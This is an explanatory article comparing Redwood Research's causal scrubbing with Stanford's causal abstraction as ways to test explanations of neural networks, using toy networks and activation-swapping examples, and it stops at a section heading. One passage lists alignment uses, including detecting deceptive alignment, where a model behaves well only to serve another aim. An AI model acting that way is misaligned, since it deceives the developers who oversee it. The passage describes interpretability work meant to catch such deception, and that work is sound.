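# Causal scrubbing and Stanford's causal abstraction: two ways to test explanations of neural networks

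## What it means to test an explanation of a neural network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts. No person writes the rules it follows, but anyone who has the weights can trace every multiplication and addition it performs. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that this trace is a complete explanation of a kind and is useful in a classroom, but does not show whether the network is safe to deploy or how it will handle an unfamiliar input. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look inside networks for procedures a person can follow. For instance, one part of a network might detect an opening quotation mark, and another might copy the mark's type forward to where the string has to close. Researchers have proposed many such procedures, but telling the correct ones from the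 merely plausible ones is a separate problem.

Two research groups developed closely related ways to test an explanation of a neural network. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), Geiger, Lu and colleagues at Stanford University set out causal abstraction, which builds on a technique some of them had first tried in 2020. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, set out the other method in *Causal Scrubbing*, posted online in 2022. Both methods change values inside a network while it runs and compare the result with what the proposed explanation implies should happen.

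### Graphs, activations and hypotheses

A computational graph is a set of nodes, running from an input to an output, that each compute a value from the nodes feeding into them. Every neural network is a computational graph, though researchers have some freedom in how they draw it. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, a node can be a layer, a neuron, or an attention head, which moves information between positions in the text. A node's value on a given input is its activation. For anything larger than a neuron, the activation is a long list of numbers.

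An explanation also needs a specific behaviour to explain. Redwood Research defines a behaviour as a function f that assigns a number to each item in a dataset D, and the quantity to explain is the average of f over D. Most often f is the loss, which measures how badly the network's prediction fits the right answer, and each item then includes that answer. The behaviour can be broad, such as having low loss on a body of text, or narrow. For example, a researcher might keep only prompts that end in a token A and contain an earlier A followed by a token B, and let f measure how strongly the network predicts B. In either case the explanation covers only D, so it may fail on other kinds of input and still be right about D.

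The explanation is a second, much smaller graph, called the high-level model, whose nodes compute things a person can name. On its own, a high-level model only describes an algorithm that could do the job. It becomes a claim about a particular network when combined with an alignment, which pairs each of its nodes with a part of that network. Together, the model and alignment form a hypothesis, which Redwood writes as a triple (G, I, c), where G is the network's graph, I is the high-level model, and c is the alignment, which Redwood calls the correspondence. Each node of I is paired with its own node in G, and if an arrow connects two nodes of I, one must also connect their partners in G. Any node of G without a partner counts as irrelevant to the behaviour.

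An alignment only pairs nodes. It does not specify how to translate an activation into its meaning, so a researcher can test whether a node represents a yes-or-no answer without first working out how the network encodes "yes" in several hundred numbers.

Redwood illustrates all this with a toy network. Its input is three numbers, x1, x2 and x3, and each item in the dataset also carries a label, true or false, that the network should predict. Nodes A, B and C receive the input and feed into node D, which determines the prediction. Under the hypothesis, A computes whether x1 exceeds 3, B computes whether x2 exceeds 3, and D takes the OR of the two, so that it is true if at least one of them is. Node C does not matter, and neither does x3. Two of Redwood's items, both with the label "true", show the high-level model at work:

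| Node of the network | Its role under the hypothesis | Value on (5, 6, 7) | Value on (8, 0, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Is x1 greater than 3? | true | true |
| B | Is x2 greater than 3? | true | false |
| C | None | – | – |
| D | A or B | true | true |

The high-level model does not have to be a good algorithm. If the OR disagrees with the label on some item, the hypothesis implies that the network gets that item wrong.

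### Why matching outputs is not enough

An obvious check is to run the network and the high-level model on many inputs and see whether their outputs agree. Disagreement counts against the hypothesis, but agreement is only weak evidence that the network reaches its answers the way the model does. For example, a network that picks the larger of x1 and x2 and then compares it with 3 agrees with the model "x1 exceeds 3 OR x2 exceeds 3" on every input, yet it has no node that holds whether x1 exceeds 3. Similarly, in Stanford AI Lab's example, a network that adds three numbers perfectly might add the first two and then the third, or the last two and then the first, and its outputs would be the same either way.

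Networks trained on the same task can learn different algorithms. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied networks that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2. Some used the "Clock", an algorithm described in earlier work. Others used the "Pizza", a quite different algorithm that was new to the literature, and some ran several procedures in parallel. Small changes to a network's settings or starting weights could change which algorithm it learned from the same training data.

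*The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) gives a limiting case. It pairs a recurrent network, whose units feed back into one another, with a simple chain that has no feedback. The two respond to inputs in exactly the same way at a chosen delay, so an experimenter who sets the input and reads the output at that delay gains no evidence about which of the two they are testing, however many trials they run. The paper also proves that every recurrent network has a feedback-free counterpart that matches it in this way.

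A stronger test examines the network's activations without changing them, but it also has a weakness. The usual tool is a probe, a small model trained to predict a property from an activation. If a probe can predict from node A whether x1 exceeds 3, the information is present at A, but the rest of the network may not use it. Geiger and colleagues prove this by building a small network where a probe succeeds on an activation that has no influence on the output.

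Neural networks are unusually easy to experiment on. A biologist can rarely set one variable inside a living cell and hold the rest fixed, but an experimenter can read and overwrite any value inside a network. This avoids the ordinary obstacles to causal inference, most of which come from things nobody can observe or control. Researchers therefore test explanations of a network by intervening on its internal values.

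### Swapping activations between inputs

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the basic experiment with a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find which parts of the model process the landmark, a researcher first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. The researcher then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, but replaces one part's activation with the one saved from the Louvre prompt. If the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that part carries information about which landmark the prompt mentions. The researcher repeats this for every part of interest.

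The base input is the prompt being run, and the source input is the prompt that supplies the replacement. The choice of source determines what the experiment can detect. Both prompts here are in English and concern a location, so the swap doesn't change either fact and cannot show where the model stores them. Using an Italian sentence about the Colosseum as the source would change the language, so the swap would pick out the parts of the model that track it.

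The Stanford papers call this operation an interchange intervention, much of the field calls it activation patching, and Redwood calls it resampling ablation. Heimersheim and Nanda treat these as labels for one technique. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a later theoretical statement of the Stanford approach, also proposes using "activation patch" and "interchange intervention" as synonyms, while noting that some authors use "patching" for other kinds of replacement too. The terms differ mostly in the purpose they imply. A researcher can patch activations just to see what happens, which, as *Inference Dynamics* (2026) observes, does not require a complete high-level model. An interchange intervention in the Stanford sense normally comes with one. "Ablation" suggests deletion, and a resampling ablation uses a randomly drawn source input to remove information that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant.

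### Four things to put in an activation's place

Suppose a researcher wants to check that node C does not matter. The researcher has to replace C's activation with another value, since the nodes after C need an input from it. To keep the arithmetic simple, let C's activation be a single number that equals 2 on half the dataset and 10 on the other half.

The easiest replacement is zero, but C never takes that value here. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) repeats an objection from earlier work that zero is arbitrary, since nothing in a network makes it mean "no information". The average, 6, takes account of the data, but C never takes that value either. Random noise is harder to judge because its effect depends on its size. Noise with a typical size of 0.1 would leave 2 and 10 easy to tell apart, so it wouldn't remove the information,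 while noise with a typical size of 100 would overwhelm all the later computation. Researchers have usually added the noise to the network's representation of the input words and let it spread from there, and Heimersheim and Nanda report that the outcome depends heavily on the noise level. With noise only slightly weaker than in the original experiments, the model can still produce the right answer.

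The remaining option is to replace C's activation with its activation on another input, drawn at random. C's activation is then still 2 half the time and 10 half the time, but it no longer depends on the current input.

Replacing an activation with its average can give quite different results from replacing it with random draws. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains that mean ablation inserts the average activation, while resampling averages the effects of inserting different activations. Suppose C is 2 half the time and 10 the other half, and a later node squares it. Mean ablation yields 6² = 36, while resampling yields 4 or 100 with equal probability, or 52 on average. A single draw gives only one of those two values, so the researcher has to repeat the experiment many times to estimate the average.

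Redwood Research argues for resampling on the grounds that when researchers say a component C doesn't matter, they usually mean that the network doesn't rely on which value of C goes with which input. The network may still rely on C having its usual spread of values. The stronger claim, that the network never uses C's output, would mean that replacing the output with enormous numbers had no effect, but in real networks this would wreck the behaviour. Resampling tests the weaker claim directly, because it keeps the distribution of C's values while breaking their link to the inputs. Setting C to zero or to its average creates a slightly different network and tests that network instead of the original.

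Redwood Research sees three problems with replacing a node's activation with a constant such as its average. First, the constant may be unlike any value the network met in training. Second, the effect on the score becomes unpredictable. Suppose a network estimates some quantity and happens to give larger answers when one irrelevant node is set to its average. The node never takes that value on real data, so training had no influence on how the network responds to it. Mean ablation then makes the node look important on data where the network tends to guess too high, but improves the score where it tends to guess too low. Third, a constant removes variation. A network trained with parts of it randomly switched off may have learned a backup that takes over when a component it normally uses is switched off. Holding the component at a constant can trigger the backup and make the component look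 unused, whereas feeding in its activations from random inputs visibly harms performance, correctly showing that the network uses it. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI nevertheless use averages in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), because they expect unnatural activations to hurt performance far more often than they help it, though they concede that the test is strictly weaker.

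Resampling only partly avoids the first problem. Each replaced activation is ordinary on its own, but the combination of old and new values may be one that no input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show this with an example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and its natural values fill a disc of radius r around the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on the edge. Combining the first number from (r, 0) with the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and so outside the disc. Some departures of this kind are harmless because later computation cancels them out. Others activate pathways that are inactive on ordinary inputs, and these can even produce the output a researcher was hoping for. Resampling still looks like the best of the four methods for the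 claim Redwood wants to test, but a surprising result may come from the swap itself.

All four share a further limit. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues note in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an earlier draft of Redwood's work, that ablations are good at showing which components matter but poor at showing what information each one processes. If random replacements at node A raise the loss, then A matters, but they would also raise it if A computed whether x1 exceeds 4 rather than 3. The OR can also hide that A matters. If the researcher runs the network on (5, 6, 7) and gives A its activation from an input where x1 is 1, D stays true because B is still true. The same happens if the researcher swaps B and leaves A alone. Somebody who tried only inputs like this one, a node at a time, would conclude that neither node does anything. To test the claim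 that A computes whether x1 exceeds 3, the researcher has to choose the source inputs more carefully, using the high-level model to work out which swaps should change the output and which should not.

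## Where the two methods came from

The Stanford method combines an experiment that two of its authors first ran in 2020 with a mathematical theory that other researchers had been developing since about 2014. Redwood's method came from a project to explain one behaviour of the language model GPT-2 and from a neighbouring organisation's ideas about arguments that fall short of proof.

### Causal models at two levels of detail

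A causal model is a set of variables, each with an equation that gives its value in terms of the others. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a chosen value. The computational graph of a neural network fits this definition, with activations as the variables, but researchers first developed the theory for other systems.

In *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (2014), Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt studied what in an image causes a person or animal to react to it. The cause is usually a feature spread over many pixels. They defined the "visual cause" of a reaction as a single variable, computed from the pixels, that holds all the causal information the image contains about that reaction. They called the pixels micro-variables and the feature a macro-variable. The Stanford papers cite the same researchers' follow-up, *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015).

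Not every way of merging variables works. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, give the example of total cholesterol, the sum of two types, LDL and HDL. Suppose one diet raises LDL by 30 units and another raises HDL by 30. Both raise the total by 30, but LDL is bad for the heart and HDL is good for it. The effect of a 30-unit rise in total cholesterol on heart disease therefore depends on which type rises, and trials that treated the total as a cause reached contradictory results.

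Rubenstein and colleagues wanted to know when a detailed model and a coarse one agree about the effects of interventions. Their condition uses two maps. The map τ turns a state of the detailed model into a state of the coarse one, and ω turns each allowed intervention on the detailed model into an intervention on the coarse one. The coarse model is an "exact transformation" of the detailed one if, for every allowed intervention i,

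τ(outcome of i in the detailed model) = outcome of ω(i) in the coarse model,

where an outcome is a probability distribution over states. Take a heated gas. One route to the answer is to change the motion of every molecule and then work out the new temperature and pressure. The other is to reason about temperature and pressure from the start. If the condition holds, both routes give the same result. Every intervention on the coarse model must also correspond to at least one on the detailed model, so that the coarse model never describes an action nobody could carry out.

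Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, thought this definition was too permissive. Because it compares probabilities, a convenient choice of distribution can hide a real difference between two models. Because a researcher may choose ω separately from τ, that choice can also hide differences between the interventions. They tightened the definition in steps, first removing its dependence on a particular distribution, then making τ determine ω, and then considering all potential interventions instead of a chosen few.

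One of their examples shows how much the choice of interventions matters. Ninety-nine voters fall into three groups of 33, and the groups respond differently to two campaign advertisements. The coarse model keeps only each group's total and the winner. It is enough to predict the effects of running any combination of the advertisements, but nothing in it clearly corresponds to making voter 3 vote yes.

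Beckers and Halpern expected constructive abstraction to be the most useful version in practice. It sorts the detailed variables into separate groups, each of which determines the value of one high-level variable. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019), which they wrote with Eberhardt, extended the theory to high-level models that are only roughly right, which matters because trained networks rarely match a simple model perfectly.

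### Stanford: has the network learned the algorithm?

Stanford's first interchange interventions came out of a question about language. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) introduced them and cites none of this theory. The paper studies networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The word "not" reverses such relations. For example, dancing implies moving, so not moving implies not dancing. A short algorithm handles every case in the paper's dataset. It finds the relation between the two words that differ, stores it, and reverses it if the sentences contain "not".

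The language model BERT learned to give the right answers, even for words it had never seen negated in training. Geiger and colleagues wanted to know whether it did so by following the algorithm. They took the question from cognitive science, where David Marr had separated what a system computes from the procedure it uses. They considered BERT's correct answers weak evidence that it followed the algorithm. Probes could detect the word relation at 34 of the 36 places examined, so the probes did not show where BERT used that relation.

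Thomas Icard, another Stanford researcher, had pointed out in 2017 that a program can be read as a causal model. This reading gave a testable prediction that changing the stored relation to its opposite value should flip the final answer. Geiger, Richardson and Potts therefore ran interchange interventions on BERT and checked whether the answer changed as the algorithm implied. They found agreement on several subsets of the data, but conceded that their method was "not yet formally grounded".

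Icard joined the project, and in 2021 Geiger and colleagues gave the method a theoretical basis in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. They chose constructive abstraction because it handles groups of variables, such as the groups of neurons that form a network's representations, and because it allows the high-level model to have far fewer connections than the network, where almost everything feeds into everything else. With this theory, a successful set of swaps could establish a defined relation between the network and the algorithm, rather than only point to a resemblance, as the 2020 paper had.

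The 2021 paper also turned the experiment into a general procedure in which researchers propose a high-level model, search for the parts of the network that might correspond to its variables, and test each candidate with interchange interventions. The paper expected the high-level models to come from linguistics and cognitive science, which have detailed theories of how people do these tasks. It aimed to show that researchers could explain a complex network causally in high-level terms, a standard that some thought unrealistic.

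The next step was to train networks to have a chosen causal structure. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), Geiger, Wu and colleagues asked whether people's knowledge of how a task works could make up for gaps in the training data. In one task, the network sees four handwritten digits in a square. The top-left digit determines which of the others to report: 0 to 3 means top right, 4 to 6 bottom left, and 7 to 9 bottom right. The high-level model reads all four digits and then selects the correct one. In interchange intervention training, the researchers swap activations between two images, make the matching swap in the high-level model, and adjust the network's weights so that its output moves towards the high-level model's. The paper, which appeared at a machine-learning conference in 2022, also introduced interchange intervention accuracy as a score for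 partial success.

By then the group described its aims more broadly. An overview from Stanford AI Lab lists questions about whether a network is robust, treats all groups fairly and is safe to deploy. The overview argues that answering them requires explanations that are provably faithful to the network's low-level details and use concepts people understand.

### Redwood: a check that needs less judgement

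Redwood started from a single explanation that its own researchers had worked out by hand. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model from OpenAI, identifies indirect objects. Given "When Anna and Tom left the shop, Tom handed the bag to", the model should continue with "Anna". Their explanation involves 26 attention heads in seven classes. They tested it for faithfulness, completeness and minimality. Faithfulness concerns whether the chosen heads preserve the behaviour by themselves, and completeness concerns whether the list includes the backup heads that do a similar job. The results supported the explanation but also pointed to gaps in it.

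Redwood Research credits this project as a strong inspiration for causal scrubbing, and Buck Shlegeris is an author of both. The project had tested its circuit, the selected set of heads, by replacing everything outside it with average activations. Causal scrubbing generalises this practice of removing parts and measuring the effect, but uses randomly drawn activations instead of averages.

Other teams checked their explanations in different ways. One team claimed to have located where GPT-2 stores facts using causal tracing, a method that corrupts a network's activations with noise and then restores them piece by piece. They then edited the neurons involved and tested whether the model behaved as if the edited fact were true. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic studied induction heads, attention heads that help a model continue a sequence it has seen before, and offered six separate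 lines of evidence. Readers assessing such work had to understand both the explanation and the behaviour in depth, and then use their judgement. Redwood feared that this would not scale to larger networks, subtler behaviours or bigger teams.

Redwood wanted a better method and modelled it on property-based testing in software. A programmer states a rule that the code should always satisfy, and the computer generates many inputs to look for a violation. In causal scrubbing, the hypothesis serves as the rule. It implies that certain activations can be swapped without harming the behaviour, and the computer swaps them. Because the test follows mechanically from the hypothesis, a researcher can run it after every revision instead of designing a new experiment each time.

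Another influence came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit working on the theory of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) study a common kind of informal mathematical reasoning. If one event has probability 1/2 and another 1/3, with no known connection between them, a sensible first estimate of the probability that both happen is 1/6, which should be revised if someone later finds a connection. They ask whether a general procedure could accept good arguments of this kind while rejecting spurious ones, and discuss possible uses in machine learning.

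Redwood took from ARC the idea that a new argument can overturn a good explanation of a network, whereas a valid proof stays valid whatever else someone proves. Causal scrubbing itself also seems to resemble ARC's estimates, in that both treat things as unconnected until somebody gives a reason to connect them. In a comment under the post, one of Redwood Research's authors described the method as a test of how well the network would do if it relied on no correlations in the input except those named in the explanation.

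Redwood knew of ARC's work and the indirect-object study before either was public. In their earlier draft, which includes an invitation to apply for a research programme by 8 November, Chan and colleagues call ARC's work unpublished and link to the indirect-object study as a shared file. Both papers appeared in November 2022, and Redwood posted causal scrubbing that December.

### What Redwood wanted explanations for

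Redwood's post lists six uses in alignment, three of which assume that people will understand the explanations. One is for researchers to check their own interpretations in a standard way, which might matter most if large interpretability projects happen shortly before developers deploy a transformative AI system. Another is for an algorithm to search a space of hypotheses for those that best predict the network's behaviour. The third is for developers to train AI systems to write explanations that score well and that people can follow.

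Redwood Research doubted that such explanations would always exist. The workings of a powerful system might be too complex for any human-sized account, or the account might be too hard to find. Much of its interest therefore lay in three uses where a computer handles the explanation and nobody, human or AI, has to understand it:

- Eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when people cannot check the answer. ARC hoped to search for objects similar to causal scrubbing's explanations and use their properties in training.
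- Detecting deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well only because doing so serves some other aim. Given a weak model that developers trust and a strong one that they don't, a computer might compare the structure of the explanations for why the two act alike.
- Relaxed adversarial training, which tries to remove bad behaviour that is too rare for random testing to find, or that occurs only on unfamiliar inputs. It needs a way to judge arguments that a network's internals would lead to such behaviour, and an improved version of causal scrubbing might provide one.

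These uses explain why Redwood cared so much about a mechanical test. If no person reads the explanation, nobody can notice that it sounds wrong, so the score is the only way to catch a bad one. Stanford AI Lab's requirement that explanations use human concepts would rule these uses out.

### In what sense the two were independent

The sources that each group acknowledges hardly overlap:

| | Stanford papers, 2020–2022 | Redwood's post, 2022 |
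|---|---|---|
| Theory | Causal models; abstraction between causal models | ARC's heuristic arguments |
| Earlier experiments on networks | Interventions on grammar and gender bias in language models; causal tracing | The indirect-object project; ablations in work on induction heads and modular addition; causal tracing |
| Where the tested explanations came from | Linguistics, logic and the structure of the task | Earlier attempts to reverse-engineer networks |
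| People thanked | Noah Goodman and Josh Rozner, in the 2021 paper | The indirect-object researchers; Paul Christiano and Mark Xu of ARC; reviewers including Neel Nanda and Jacob Steinhardt |

Causal tracing is the only recent method in both columns. It dates from 2022, so it could not have suggested Stanford's 2020 experiment. The Stanford group also knew the research tradition Redwood worked in. In its overview, the group cites earlier work on circuits and proposes causal abstraction as a way to make circuit explanations testable.

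The documents give good evidence that the two efforts had independent motives. Stanford's researchers began by asking whether networks learn the procedures that linguists describe, while Redwood's wanted a tool for aligning powerful AI. Their aims had converged somewhat by 2022, when both groups mentioned safety, but neither had taken its purpose from the other. Whether either group borrowed from the other's method or cited its work are separate questions.

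The case for independent invention is weaker, but only on Redwood's side. Stanford's independence is beyond doubt, since its 2020 and 2021 papers came out before Redwood had published anything on causal scrubbing. The draft and the post plausibly explain how Redwood's method grew out of ablation experiments and ARC's ideas, with no step that needs Stanford's work. But the Stanford papers had been public for up to two and a half years, and neither document shows whether the Redwood team had read them. Even if the team had, nothing in the draft or the post suggests that it derived its method from Stanford's.

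Stanford had nothing from Redwood to cite. Redwood's discussion of related work covers ablation, causal tracing and ARC's heuristic explanations, but does not mention the Stanford papers or the theory behind them. This omission is poor evidence about where causal scrubbing came from, because Redwood may never have seen the Stanford papers, or may have read them and considered them too different to discuss.

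## Stanford's test: intervening on the network and the explanation together

In Stanford's test, researchers make the same change in the network and in the high-level model, then check whether the two still give the same answer. If node A of the toy network represents whether x1 exceeds 3, then forcing A to its "false" activation should affect the network just as setting "x1 exceeds 3" to false affects the high-level model. Researchers usually can't check everything the definition behind the test requires.

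### The definition of causal abstraction

Rubenstein and colleagues' condition compares probability distributions. Stanford's version treats a network as deterministic, so the same input and the same intervention always produce the same activations, and the condition becomes an equation between lists of values. In the notation of *Causal Abstraction*, a high-level model H abstracts a network L if, for every intervention i that has a counterpart in H,

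τ(Solve(L_i)) = Solve(H_ω(i)).

- L_i is the network with intervention i in force, so that some nodes hold values the experimenter chose instead of the ones they would have computed.
- Solve(L_i) is the full list of values that the nodes of L_i then take.
- τ and ω are Rubenstein and colleagues' maps for states and for interventions, so Solve(H_ω(i)) lists the values in H after the matching intervention.

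On the left side, we intervene on the network and then translate the result; on the right, we translate the intervention and then carry it out in the high-level model. Supplying an input also counts as an intervention because it sets the input nodes, so the equation also requires the outputs to match on ordinary runs, when we change nothing inside the network.

Suppose that in the toy network A holds 2 when x1 exceeds 3 and −2 otherwise, and B does the same for x2. An experimenter runs the network on (5, 0, 7) and forces A to −2. B also holds −2, because x2 is 0, so both values translate to "false". The translated intervention sets "x1 exceeds 3" to false in the high-level model, where A, B and D are then all false. The equation holds for this intervention if the network's D also translates to "false".

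In constructive abstraction, the version Stanford chose, the alignment determines both τ and ω. Each high-level node X has a group of network nodes, Π_X, and a map, π_X, from the activations of that group to the values of X. Redwood's hypotheses pair nodes without including such maps. Network nodes that correspond to no high-level node go into a leftover group. An intervention on the network has a counterpart in H only if it replaces whole groups. If four neurons jointly represent "x1 exceeds 3", then changing two of them corresponds to nothing in H, and the definition places no condition on the effect.

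*Causal Abstraction* proves that every alignment is a combination of three operations: dropping the leftover nodes, merging each group into one variable, and merging values that mean the same thing. An example from philosophy shows why merging values can improve an explanation. A bird that has learned to peck at anything red will peck at a crimson target, but naming crimson as the cause wrongly suggests that the bird would ignore a scarlet one.

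### One interchange intervention, step by step

Checking the equation directly would require knowing τ. Interchange interventions produce matching changes in the two graphs without it. Erik Jenner and colleagues, in a post comparing several ways to test explanations, describe a procedure that comes to this:

1. Choose one or more nodes of the network.
2. Draw a base input from the dataset, and a source input for each chosen node.
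3. Fix each chosen node at the activation it takes on its source input, and fix its counterpart in the high-level model at the value it takes on that same source input.
4. Run both graphs on the base input with those nodes held fixed, and compare the outputs.

Take (5, 0, 7) as the base input and (2, 6, 4) as the source input, and intervene on A. The high-level model gives these values:

| Run | A: x1 exceeds 3 | B: x2 exceeds 3 | D: A or B |
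|---|---|---|---|
| Base input (5, 0, 7) | true | false | true |
| Source input (2, 6, 4) | false | true | true |
| Base input, with A from the source | false | false | false |

The hypothesis therefore predicts that the output changes from "true" to "false", and the network's output has to change in the same way. This pair of inputs is a good test because the correct answer for both is "true", so a network that carried over its answer from either run would fail.

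The same is true of the network that picks the larger of x1 and x2 and checks whether it exceeds 3. Suppose a researcher mistakenly pairs A with the node that holds the larger number. That node holds 5 on the base input and 6 on the source input, so the swap replaces 5 with 6 and the output stays true, but the high-level model predicts false. This single swap shows that the explanation is wrong, even though it agrees with the network on every ordinary input.

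The test also checks predictions that the output will not change. On (5, 6, 7), B masks the effect of swapping A, so the network fails the test if its output flips. If a chosen node has no counterpart in the high-level model, as with C, nothing in that model changes, so the network's output should not change either.

Stanford AI Lab applies the same steps to the network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third. The first sum is 4 on the base input (1, 3, 5) and 9 on the source input (4, 5, 6). Replacing the 4 with the 9 gives 9 + 5 = 14, so the network should output 14 when the experimenter swaps the matching activation. If the network actually adds the last two numbers first, and a researcher mistakes the node holding that sum for one holding the sum of the first two, the swap replaces 3 + 5 = 8 with 5 + 6 = 11, and the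 network outputs 1 + 11 = 12 instead of 14.

Changing the source input to (4, 5, 0) should still give 14, because the first sum doesn't include the third number. In a densely connected network, the third number feeds into the node being tested, and the node's activation may correlate with it. But Geiger and colleagues point out that a successful test shows this information has no causal role there.

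A single match is only one piece of evidence. The 2021 paper's condition requires the network and the high-level model to agree on every pair of base and source inputs. If each of the three numbers is a digit from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs, so each node has a million pairs to check.

The procedure also assumes that someone has proposed which node to swap. Stanford AI Lab describes the number of possible alignments in a large network as astronomical, because a high-level node might correspond to one activation, part of one, or several together. The group used probes to find promising locations. To rule out parts that contribute nothing, it used attribution methods, which score how much each part of a network contributes to its output. A poor search can still miss structure that is there, so a failed test counts against a particular alignment but does not show that the network lacks the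 algorithm.

### Why nobody has to translate the activations

In the swap on A, whatever activation the network's A takes on (2, 6, 4) counts as "false", because the high-level model gives "false" for A on that input. The swap therefore did not use the fact that −2 means "false".

*Causal Abstraction* uses this idea to construct the missing maps. If a group of network nodes has a certain activation on some input, that activation means the value the high-level node takes on the same input. A researcher only has to supply the groups and the meaning of the inputs.

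This construction can fail, and when it does, the hypothesis is wrong. In the network that picks the larger number, the inputs (6, 1, 0) and (1, 6, 0) both put a 6 in the node that the researcher paired with A. But x1 exceeds 3 only in the first, so the map would have to send 6 to both "true" and "false". No map can do that, so the high-level model is not an abstraction of the network under this alignment.

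The construction assigns no meaning to activations that no input produces, and the test never inserts them. "Every intervention" in the definition therefore covers only the interventions that swaps can produce. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) treats abstraction based on interchange interventions as a separate notion from constructive abstraction. The restriction seems reasonable for explaining how a network handles its usual inputs, but a hypothesis can pass the test and still be no guide to what happens when someone sets A to an arbitrary number.

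Writing down the maps can be far harder than running the test. Jenner and colleagues give an extreme case in which a network node stores its input scrambled by a one-way permutation, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to undo, while the matching high-level node stores the input unscrambled. Translating the activation would require undoing the permutation, but an interchange intervention only requires running both graphs forwards.

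### Checking every swap: hierarchical equality

*Causal Abstraction* works through an example small enough to check completely. The input is four shapes, each a triangle, a square or a pentagon. The answer is "true" if the first two shapes match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. Two pentagons followed by two triangles give "true". A pentagon and a square followed by a triangle and a square also give "true". Two pentagons followed by a triangle and a square give "false".

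The obvious algorithm has two intermediate nodes. Y1 is true if the first two shapes match, Y2 is true if the last two match, and the output is true if Y1 equals Y2.

The network in this example encodes each shape as a pair of numbers, so it has eight input neurons. Its designers set the weights by hand so that it follows the algorithm. Four neurons in the first hidden layer compare the first two shapes and correspond to Y1, while the other four compare the last two shapes and correspond to Y2. Later hidden neurons don't correspond to any variable in the algorithm. The network has two output neurons, and the one with the larger value gives the answer.

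In one example, the base input is (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square) and the source input is (square, pentagon, triangle, triangle). The correct answer for both is "false", because exactly one pair matches in each. The experiment keeps the base input's Y1, which is true, and replaces Y2 with its value from the source input, which is also true. The high-level model now outputs "true", and so does the network after the corresponding swap of four neurons.

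Because the task is so small, the number of experiments is easy to work out:

| Experiment | Inputs to choose | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| No swap | One input | 3⁴ = 81 |
| Swap Y1 only | Base and one source | 81² = 6,561 |
| Swap Y2 only | Base and one source | 81² = 6,561 |
| Swap Y1 and Y2 together | Base and two sources | 81³ = 531,441 |

There are 544,644 experiments on the network, and most of them correspond to the same high-level experiment as others do. When Y1 and Y2 are both fixed, the high-level model has only 81 × 2 × 2 = 324 distinct cases, one for each combination of base input and truth values. The repetition is useful because the network may represent "these shapes match" differently for triangles and for squares, and each of those activations has to work as a replacement for any other. The paper's accompanying code confirms that the equation holds in every experiment.

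The weights in this example were set by hand, so it demonstrates the method but doesn't reveal how trained networks work. The paper reports that looking at the weights of a network that learned the task from examples gives no insight into whether it uses the algorithm. The relevant information may not be stored in separate neurons, and finding it required another method, distributed alignment search.

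Trained networks seldom pass every swap, so results are usually summarized by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps on which the two graphs agree. This single percentage doesn't show whether the failures follow a pattern. A hypothesis that fails on a third of all swaps might be nearly perfect for one kind of input and useless for another, which would call for a different revision than failures scattered at random. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses the results for individual pairs of inputs to divide the input space into a region where the hypothesis works well and one where it works poorly. A researcher can then look for what distinguishes the inputs in the two regions.

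### What comparing outputs can miss

The definition requires every node of the high-level model to have the right value after an intervention, but the procedure checks only the final output. Jenner and colleagues attribute this difference to the lack of a translation from the network's activations to high-level values. A swap can combine activations that never occur together, so a later node may take an activation that no single input produces. The researcher then has no input from which to interpret that activation and cannot say whether it matches the high-level value. The final outputs can still be compared because both graphs give them in the same form.

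Hierarchical equality avoids this difficulty because the groups for Y1 and Y2 come directly after the input and neither feeds into the other. Each group therefore always holds an activation that some real input produces. This is not guaranteed for high-level models with several steps in a row.

Checking only outputs lets some wrong explanations pass. In the extreme case, the network and the high-level model both give one fixed answer for every input, so the high-level model can contain any intermediate steps. For a milder case in the toy network, suppose a researcher adds a node for "x3 is even" to the high-level model and pairs it with C, but D in that model doesn't depend on the new node. If the network's D doesn't depend on C either, swapping C never changes either output, and the hypothesis passes even if C is zero on every input.

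The full definition rejects this hypothesis. C is zero on both (5, 0, 7) and (5, 0, 4), but x3 is even in only one of them, so C cannot represent whether x3 is even. Jenner and colleagues describe such extra mechanisms as "hallucinated". They suggest that preferring simpler explanations might exclude them, but do not know whether this would close the gap completely. This preference would work in the toy case, since deleting the extra node changes no prediction. It is less obvious how to handle a superfluous step in the middle of a useful chain.

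Lorenz and Tull propose a stricter definition than constructive abstraction. In their "mechanism-level" form, agreement about the effects of interventions is not enough, because each step of the high-level model must also match a particular piece of the network's computation. They leave open how often typical examples of abstraction meet this condition.

### Why changing one node at a time is not enough

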